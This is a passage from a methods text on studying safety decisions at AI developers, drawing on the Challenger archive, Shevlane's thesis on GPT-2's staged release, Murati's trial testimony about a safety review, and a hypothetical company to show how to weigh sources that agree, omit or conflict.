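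After the Challenger disaster, many people concluded that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan initially thought much the same and expected to write about misconduct. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she read a large archive left by the investigation, including NASA's engineering documents and transcripts of government interviews with about 160 people. She also conducted her own interviews.

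Vaughan found evidence in the archive that contradicted her first explanation, that NASA managers had broken rules. The managers had repeatedly waived a requirement concerning the seals, which to an outsider looked like ignoring it. But NASA's procedures allowed waivers, and the managers had followed the required steps.

Earlier documents suggested a different explanation. Engineers first found damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981. They investigated, ran tests and calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and formal reviews approved the next flight. Each decision made the next one easier to defend. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", meaning that a group comes to see as normal what it would once have treated as a warning.

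Dated documents from the archive showed what engineers had concluded before the accident, without the benefit of hindsight. Interviews helped Vaughan understand the documents' language. NASA's paperwork listed the loss of the shuttle and its crew as the possible result of failure for hundreds of components. Engineers saw such an entry as a standard classification, but an outsider might read it as a desperate warning.

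Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, thought Vaughan's explanation gave too much weight to culture and too little to managers' power over engineers. He and Vaughan could both be right, about different stages. At the meeting on the last night, Thiokol's engineers objected and their managers overruled them, which supports Perrow. But in the preceding years, engineers themselves had often judged the damaged seals acceptable, which fits Vaughan's explanation.

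A researcher who looked only at Larkmere's latest release might blame the founder's promise to a client, while records of the two earlier releases could show the engineers becoming used to odd results. But researchers who study AI developers rarely have an archive like Vaughan's. Investigators assembled most of it because seven people had died, and companies seldom open their files after a release that went well.

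### Interviews and public sources on GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text it received, left a public record as it happened. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version, saying that people might misuse the full model, for example to produce fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This approach became known as staged release.

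Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, held between 2019 and 2021, and on public sources such as blog posts and Twitter. Shevlane wanted to know how concern about risk changes the way researchers share their work. Normally they publish the code, and often the trained model, so that others can check the results. Shevlane writes that AI systems travel the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people treat them as scientific knowledge and not as hazardous machines.

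Public sources establish the order of events and show how outsiders justified their actions at the time. In the summer of 2019, an undergraduate named Connor Leahy announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would release his version, then explained online why he had decided not to. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy. The posts show that OpenAI could delay but not control access to such a model.

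Interviews are most useful for learning what happened in private. Shevlane's account covers what happened inside the laboratory before the announcement and companies' attempts to coordinate, and a blog post gives at best a tidy summary of such discussions. Interviewees who disliked the policy could also explain objections they had not wanted to post under their own names. But staff who took part in the decision had an interest in describing it as cautious, and critics at the time suspected a publicity stunt. Internal messages from before the announcement would be better evidence of the motive than either group's account.

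Job advertisements help explain why the usual way of sharing research was hard to change. Shevlane points out that they often ask for papers at leading conferences, and that companies sometimes consider publications when deciding on promotions. A researcher who withholds work because it might be dangerous may therefore have a harder time getting hired or promoted.

The thesis also shows how people can meet a new requirement without revealing much. In 2020, NeurIPS began asking authors to describe the broader impact of their work. Shevlane discusses authors' incentive to avoid controversial topics in these statements, and reprints five chosen at random. Random selection is a good precaution against showing only the emptiest statements.

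Publishing every model by default may create risks, and Shevlane describes how developers tried to change this practice. Shevlane doesn't try to establish how dangerous the models were, so the thesis is good evidence about the practice and the resistance to changing it, but it can't show that open release made harm more likely.

### Sworn testimony and public statements about OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of betraying the organisation's non-profit mission. The trial began in April 2026 and produced testimony about a safety decision the company had not described publicly. Several earlier statements concern the same period.

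| Date | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The board's announcement that it had dismissed Altman | Altman was "not consistently candid" with the board |
| November 2023 | A memo to staff from the chief operating officer, which reached the press | The dismissal was not a response to the company's safety practices |
| March 2024 | OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's review | The dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety |
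| May 2026 | Sworn video testimony by Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer | Altman wrongly told her that a new model did not need a safety review |

*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting…* (Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to bypass an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no". According to the website AI Directory, the general counsel had given her a different account, and she sent the model to the board despite what Altman had told her.

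Murati's testimony does not necessarily contradict the earlier statements. Those statements concern the board's reasons for dismissing Altman, whereas she described one incident. Directors who did not think any product was unsafe could still lose trust in an executive who gave inaccurate information about a safety procedure. But someone who had read only the public statements would have had no reason to ask about this review.

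Murati could report first-hand what Altman told her, but she knew what the lawyers had decided only by asking them, and the general counsel was better placed to know. Altman might also have misunderstood the lawyers, so even if what he told her was false, that does not prove he lied. A message between Murati and the general counsel from that day would be stronger evidence than anyone's memory years later.

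Everyone involved had something at stake. Musk wanted damages and Altman's removal, and OpenAI argued that he was trying to harm a competitor to his own AI company, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Murati now runs another AI company. But she could have been prosecuted for lying, and she did not play up the safety issue. In TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), she calls her criticism of Altman "completely management related".

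The most memorable exhibits may be the least useful for a study of risk. Fortune (2026) describes text messages from the days after the dismissal, in which Altman asked whether things were going well or badly and Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange shows how she saw the crisis then, but nothing about the safety review. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's move away from its original structure, so a researcher can't use the verdict to determine whose account of the review was right.

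If Murati's account is accurate, one executive prevented a risk-making practice by checking what she had heard. An interviewer at another laboratory could ask who is allowed to exempt a model from review and how anyone would confirm that an exemption was real.

### What to do when sources agree, omit something or conflict

Checking a finding against evidence of a different kind is called triangulation. The comparison can have three results, and each needs a different response.

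If the sources agree, the researcher should trace each one back to the person or instrument that recorded the event. Suppose Larkmere's founder says the test found nothing serious, a trade magazine repeats it, and an investor's newsletter quotes the magazine. All three accounts depend on the founder. The engineer's memory of a launch on day six and the release log are two separate sources, unless the engineer looked at the log before the interview. The researcher can check by asking, "How do you remember the date?"

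Before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote a long memo to fellow board members criticising him. Sutskever later testified that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Where the memo and Murati's testimony agree, both may rely on her, so a researcher may have only one source.

If the documents don't mention something, the researcher should find out whether the people who wrote them would normally have recorded it. The minutes of Larkmere's planning meeting contain the entry "safety: no blockers" and no objections. Suppose the researcher starts by assuming a 50% chance that somebody objected. If the minute-taker records 80% of objections, the lack of a recorded objection lowers that probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1) = 17%. If the minute-taker records only 10%, it lowers the probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 47%.

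A researcher can estimate how much a company leaves out of its records by comparing the minutes of meetings with an observer's notes or with what several participants independently remember. The researcher can also ask whether staff discuss delicate matters by telephone, whether the company deletes old messages, and whether lawyers have advised people not to write certain things down. Interviews can fill the gaps, but the report should make clear which parts of the account rest only on interviews.

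When sources conflict, the researcher should first check that they describe the same thing. Larkmere's release note and test plan only seem to conflict, because the note doesn't say that the testing was complete. If a real conflict remains, these questions help:

1. Who saw the event, and who only heard about it?
2. When did each person write or speak, and did they already know how things turned out?
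3. What did each person stand to gain or lose by changing the account?
4. What other record should exist if one account is true?

For example, if the founder told a client on day seven that testing had finished, but the results file contains entries from day nine, the file is the better source. Software dated the entries automatically, and the founder wanted to reassure the client. The disagreement between the head of product and the safety engineer about who cleared the launch is harder to resolve. Each would benefit from blaming the other, and the phrase "no blockers" fits both accounts. Unless another record turns up, the researcher should report both versions instead of siding with the more plausible speaker.

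People who describe their own mistakes deserve somewhat more trust, since they usually have less to gain. But an engineer might admit to a small oversight to protect a colleague who made a larger one.

### Is fieldwork closer to the truth?

Howard Becker and Blanche Geer claim that observation gives the most complete data, and this is true of many small actions that nobody records. A later researcher could not have learned from documents that the chief executive of Sappington's start-up shifted in his chair when someone asked about a harmful use of the product. But a complete account of one meeting can mislead researchers about a decision that took years.

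An observer on the telephone conference before the *Challenger* launch would have seen managers pressure engineers, and could reasonably have concluded that this pressure explained the disaster. Vaughan could see from the archive how the same organisations had approved earlier flights with damaged seals. An ethnographer there since 1981 might have noticed the pattern too, but would have had to pick the joint with those seals from thousands of components before anyone knew it mattered.

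Observers can also hear a false statement without realising that it is false. Someone sitting beside Murati would have heard Altman say that the lawyers had cleared the model. To learn that they hadn't, the observer would have had to talk to the lawyers or read a record of their advice.

Private documents from the tobacco industry revealed more than sworn testimony. In April 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Weeks later, newspapers reported on leaked files from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 memo, its general counsel had written that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". The US Justice Department investigated the executives but brought no perjury charges. They had testified only about their beliefs, which a memo from 31 years earlier could not disprove.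 But the memo showed that the idea had been familiar inside the company for decades, which a researcher interviewing those executives would have struggled to learn.

A fieldworker probably could not have got into the company to observe such discussions, and staff might have avoided having them in front of a visitor. People writing to a trusted colleague don't have to worry about what a stranger thinks of them. This advantage of internal messages weakens once the writers expect a court or a journalist to read them, and employees of frontier laboratories now have good reason to expect both. They may write less down, or write messages meant to look good later.

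The best source therefore depends on the fact being sought. At Larkmere, the log is the best source for the launch date, and an observer is the best source for how the planning meeting moved from the four odd results to prices. Only the founder and the client know what the founder promised by telephone, so a researcher who wants to know whether the deadline was real has to interview both.
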